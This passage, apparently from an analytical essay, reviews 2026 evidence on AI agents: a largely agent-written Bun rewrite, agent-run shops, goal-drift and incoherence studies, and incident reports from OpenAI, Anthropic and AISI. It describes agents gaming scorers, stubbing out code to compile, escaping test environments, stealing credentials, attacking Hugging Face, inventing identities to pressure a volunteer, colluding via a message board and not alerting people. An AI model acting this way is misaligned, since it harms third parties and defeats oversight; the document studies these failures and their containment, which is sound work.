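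The agents translated the whole program in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. None of it worked yet. A reorganisation of the code exposed about 16,000 errors that the agents had to fix before the program would run. When they first ran the full test suite, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Eleven days after the work began, every test passed on all six types of computer, and Sumner merged more than a million new lines into the main version of Bun. The computing would have cost a customer about $165,000.

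Sumner spent most of this time reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full run, the agents were undoing each other's unsaved work, so he had certain commands banned. Later, while trying to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

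The agents recorded 6,502 sets of changes. A person spending five minutes reviewing each one would have needed 542 hours, or about 68 eight-hour days. Sumner could finish in 11 days only because he did not approve each change. He checked that the agents' reviews were catching real errors, compared a lot of the new code with the old, and confirmed that the tests were really running.

Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, objected to what he called a million lines of unreviewed code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old version should be good enough for the new one. "Unreviewed" is an exaggeration, since agents reviewed every line and Sumner read some of it, but the question is fair. Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that the tests had missed, but neither the compiler nor the tests can catch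 a change in behaviour that no test covers.

The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from lines that looked the same in Zig and Rust but worked differently. In one case, a needed instruction sat inside a safety check. Zig ran the check in every version of the program, but Rust left out both the check and the instruction in the released version. The reviewers were all copies of Claude, so they may have tended to miss the same faults, though a human reviewer could easily have missed this fault too.

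Kelley admitted that he had not expected the technology to be able to do the rewrite. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy.

Few jobs suit agents as well as this one did, because the old program defined the right behaviour and more than a million automatic checks could compare the new one with it. Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company moved ten other code packages to new languages in a month, so the Bun port was probably not a fluke, but those packages presumably had tests as well.

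### Do people keep the strategic decisions?

Drexler predicted that competition would lead people to hand tactical decisions to AI but give them little reason to hand over strategic ones. Sumner's project fits this prediction. He chose the new language and the method and decided when to merge, while agents decided how to translate each function.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as the user's or Claude's. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

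Drexler expected people to choose among options that an AI suggests, and Claude Code often works this way. In Anthropic's earlier study, Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops.

Users also seem able to delegate a lot of work while staying in charge of the plan. Each prompt from a user with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Experts give more precise directions, so one instruction can cover more work. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, the number rose to about 16, so agents do act somewhat less autonomously when users keep control.

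The study leaves out automated runs with no person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The planning decisions it covers, such as how to fix a bug, are also much smaller than the national strategies Drexler had in mind, and he gave no rule for such small decisions. His forecast has held so far for programming with a person present. It has been tested little at the level of a whole business, because companies rarely let an AI decide what to sell or whom to hire.

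### Shops run by agents

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has deliberately let agents make such decisions. In 2025 it and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instruction to "generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers and set prices.

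The agent running the shop lost money. According to Anthropic, it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic then upgraded the model and added a second agent as "chief executive" to set goals and approve strategies. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop began to make money. Because Anthropic made both changes, the result does not show which one helped. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a similar vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom was also easy to exploit.

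In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-sized shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and told an agent named Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it", according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, and it chooses the products and sets the prices. People still greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna made at least one early mistake, reported in Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). These accounts date from the shop's first month, too early to tell whether it can pay its rent.

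Andon Labs also set up a café in Stockholm, where an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they labelled a "Hall of Shame". Willison (2026) quotes these stories from Andon Labs in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

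The café had no automatic check like Bun's test suite to reject an order for eggs when the kitchen had no stove, so the baristas had to catch the mistake. Although Mona was nominally in charge, the staff did much of the supervision. The shops therefore give other businesses little reason to hand over strategy to agents yet, which fits Drexler's forecast. This evidence covers only a few agents, though, and the office shop improved within months.

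OpenClaw, the agent that people run continuously on their own computers, gives individuals something similar. Staufer and colleagues say it helped raise attention to agents and concern about them to new heights, but that doesn't show how well it works. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, the agents with the most autonomy often did dull jobs, such as checking that computer systems were working, sending meeting reminders or watching an inbox for urgent messages. Some traded cryptocurrency for profit, an open-ended goal, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

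## Do agents keep to the tasks they are given?

Companies mostly give agents bounded tasks, and Eric Drexler's case for the safety of AI services relied on tasks being bounded. He argued that an agent has little reason to gather resources if its task has a defined end, and that developers can keep independent components from conspiring. Both arguments assume that the agent keeps to its task, but it might lose track of the task over a long run, or pursue it so persistently that it ignores the limits it was given.

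### Losing track of the goal

An agent told to raise an online shop's profits might begin by selling old stock at a discount. If it keeps discounting after the old stock has gone, it has drifted from its goal. In *Technical Report* (2025), Rauno Arike and three colleagues measured this drift in language model agents. They gave an agent a goal, then either put a competing goal in its surroundings or had it pursue another goal as a means to an end, and checked how far its behaviour moved from a neutral baseline. Their method could track an agent over more than 100,000 fragments of text, about the length of a novel.

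Every agent tended to drift further from its goal when it had to adapt over a long period, and when something in the setting pushed against that goal. The researchers also found evidence that agents copy patterns in the preceding text more readily as that text gets longer. An agent that has cut prices 200 times has 200 examples of price-cutting in its preceding text and perhaps one sentence about profit, so a model that first learned to continue documents may well keep cutting prices.

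*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up to that work, concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. It cites Vending-Bench, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's simulation of a vending-machine business, in which even capable models failed catastrophically on runs of more than 20 million tokens.

Drift makes agents less useful, but it doesn't look much like the danger that worried Bostrom. An agent that forgets what it was doing is unlikely to carry out a long hostile plan, though it may just as easily forget a prohibition.

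### A wrong aim or a hot mess?

When an agent fails at a long task, it may have pursued the wrong thing consistently or simply blundered, and a single failure can look the same either way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these possibilities by running the same model on the same task, usually at least 30 times. An error that recurs in every run suggests a consistent wrong aim or a fixed misunderstanding. One that changes from run to run does not. They divided a model's error into two parts,

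error = bias² + variance,

and defined incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

The sums are over all the tasks. An incoherence of 0 means the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and a value near 1 means its errors follow no pattern.

Suppose two agents each repair a shop's checkout many times, and ten hidden tests check every repair. One agent always leaves out refunds, so it fails the same two tests every time. The other fails each test at random 20% of the time.

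| | Always fails the same two tests | Fails each test 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Incoherence | 0% | 80% |

Both agents fail a fifth of the tests on average, but only the first behaves as if it had decided to leave refunds alone. Hägele and colleagues applied this measure to programming using SWE-bench, a set of real software faults. For multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, they used a similar formula based on the probabilities a model gave each answer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models.

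Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually spend longer on harder questions, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, the researchers also split each model's attempts at the same question or software bug into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

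Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers to one question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but a company can't average actions such as emailing a customer.

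Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the older arguments about a single-minded maximiser poorly describe how advanced AI will fail.

I would not lean on the result about size, because part of it may be arithmetic.

If the second agent in the table improves until it fails each test only 5% of the time, its incoherence rises from 80% to 95%, even though it has improved in every respect. This effect can't explain the result about length, because the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

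The larger limitation is that every task had a right answer and a score the researchers trusted. They warn that when developers specify an objective badly, the gap between that objective and what people wanted could become the main source of error as other errors shrink. Their programming measure also counts only which tests pass, so an agent that passes them all by cheating has an error of zero. The study is good evidence about whether agents reach a target, but it contains almost no evidence about the methods they use.

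### Impossible tasks at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and meant to isolate each one. Every agent was instructed to use only the specified weakness, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken that way.

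METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that agents, usually ones given impossible tasks, had looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of one another in a shared system for installing software. On July 8 the agents turned part of that system into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

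Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's published description and assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, although OpenAI had not set one up and an agent could have passed just by submitting the string.

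That search led them to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. On July 11 about 700 of them joined an attack on the company's systems and reached private database records and code. The attackers included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Early on July 12 most of the agents stopped, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

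METR had an AI model label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could assign several motives to one agent.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
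| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One explained why it was continuing anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea.

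Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks because the results would help others, and "recruiters" pressed agents with little budget left to volunteer. Most volunteers already expected to fail, so they often gave up little. Even so, an agent that ruins its own task to help others is no longer doing the job it was given.

These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that METR used to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. METR warns that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators also did not examine how training produced the behaviour.

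According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. METR reports that agents gained control of the shared software system on June 26 and overloaded it on July 4. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the earlier messages, and approved a restart on July 7. Within a day, agents were leaving one another messages again.

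### Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

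The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. It eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that on the real internet its plan would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The harmful software it published ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern in the newest model's behaviour but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

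The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a simulated break-in by seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

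| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs reviewed | 122 runs |
| Attacked real systems or people | About 700 agents | 6 runs | 10 runs |
| Internet access | Blocked, until agents found a way out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions | Use only the intended weakness | Everything is simulated | Attack the named networks, with no rules for using the internet |

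Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI recorded, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. However, the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, as had OpenAI and Anthropic in their tests.

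### Bounded ends, unbounded means

By the usual standard, the tasks in all these tests were bounded. Each had a defined end and a limited budget, unlike an open-ended goal such as "make money". Agents still broke into companies and invented people, which is close to what the pessimists predicted. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

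Bostrom claimed that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources. Drexler replied that this holds only for goals that concern the indefinite future. The July agents had a few days at most, yet two-thirds of the sample still sought infrastructure or credentials. Credentials are useful to an agent that can use them before its deadline, so a short task reduces the value of resources without removing it.

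The problem is worse when the task is impossible, because the agent never finishes and can use its whole budget looking for other ways to pass. Suppose a pass scores 1 and everything else scores 0. An agent that truthfully reports that the task can't be done scores 0, while one that tries a trick with a 5% chance of success averages 0.05. If correctly reporting that the task is impossible scored 0.3, a trick would have to work more than 30% of the time to score better on average.

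ExploitGym was a test and its scores did not train the models, so any such habit must have come from earlier training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments that the company knew were open to cheating. In simulated versions of the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Another language model played the part of the outside world in these simulations, so they are weaker evidence than the incidents themselves, but they suggest that agents can learn to overstep from the same kind of scoring that makes them persistent.

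Hägele and colleagues had expected accidents more than coherent misbehaviour, and the July attack had features of both. Agents often had no clear account of how Hugging Face would help them, and some followed theories that were wrong. But hundreds of them kept trying to get a passing score they had not earned. This persistence fits the warning about badly specified objectives better than the prediction of accidents.

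### Faulty containment

The companies put more emphasis on the test conditions. Anthropic wrote in July that it had seen "no evidence" of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. AISI likewise concluded that its agent had acted to complete its assigned task. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report and thought the agent there "wasn't trying to break things".

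METR's evidence partly supports this reading. The agents' reasoning kept returning to the scorer, and one of the main coordinators of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing useful, though its run ended soon afterwards, so this is not certain. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. Agents near the end of their budgets did pass notes and unfinished projects to others, so their aims outlasted individual runs in that respect, but the projects were still about getting a pass.

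Ordinary customers also get models with more safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed these claims, but AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

Faulty containment can't be the whole explanation. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The companies' judgements also became harsher over the summer. By August 31 Anthropic was describing its incidents as a failure of both security and alignment, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned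 tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour to May and considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August. It now asks testing partners to confirm that a task is solvable, to watch runs as they happen, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that the agent may discover to be false ("You do not have internet access").

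These changes are based on the view that people have to enforce a task's limits. The evidence from 2026 partly supports Drexler's claim. Giving agents a defined task seems to have kept their aims narrow, and there is no good evidence that any of them wanted something lasting for itself. But a defined task did not limit what the agents would do to finish it.

### Did the agents collude?

Drexler thought developers could readily prevent collusion among AI systems and listed conditions for doing so. OpenAI's agents met almost none of them.

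| Drexler's condition | OpenAI's agents in July |
|---|---|
| Many systems with different training | About 95% ran on one internal model, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Different information | Over 70,000 shared messages and files |
| Some systems with the job of criticising others | All or nearly all had the same kind of task |
| No memory of earlier problems | Notes on the board outlasted the agents that wrote them |

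The incident therefore can't refute his claim that developers can prevent collusion by meeting those conditions, but it does count against his claim that they can do so "readily". OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents and knew that earlier ones had misused the same system, but failed to close the channel. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the company's models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

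AISI's test bears on real diversity among agents, a condition that OpenAI did not meet. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. No evidence suggests that the two agents had an agreement, but another agent had posted public offers to work with others on the same challenge. Different training may do little to keep agents apart if they share a task and can all reach the same website.

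The AI critics Drexler proposed also need a person to report to. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. The agents were evidently too alike for their numbers to provide a safeguard. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and a critic with that job and a direct way to contact a person might have behaved differently. Nobody has tested this at a similar scale.

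His less confident warning, that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, better matches what happened in July. Without being told to organise, the agents divided the work into specialised teams, gave some agents ownership of shared files, and adopted signals for holding or vetoing an action. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed its orders further down. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions. If so, the training that makes teams of agents useful also made it easier for these agents to form a team without being asked.
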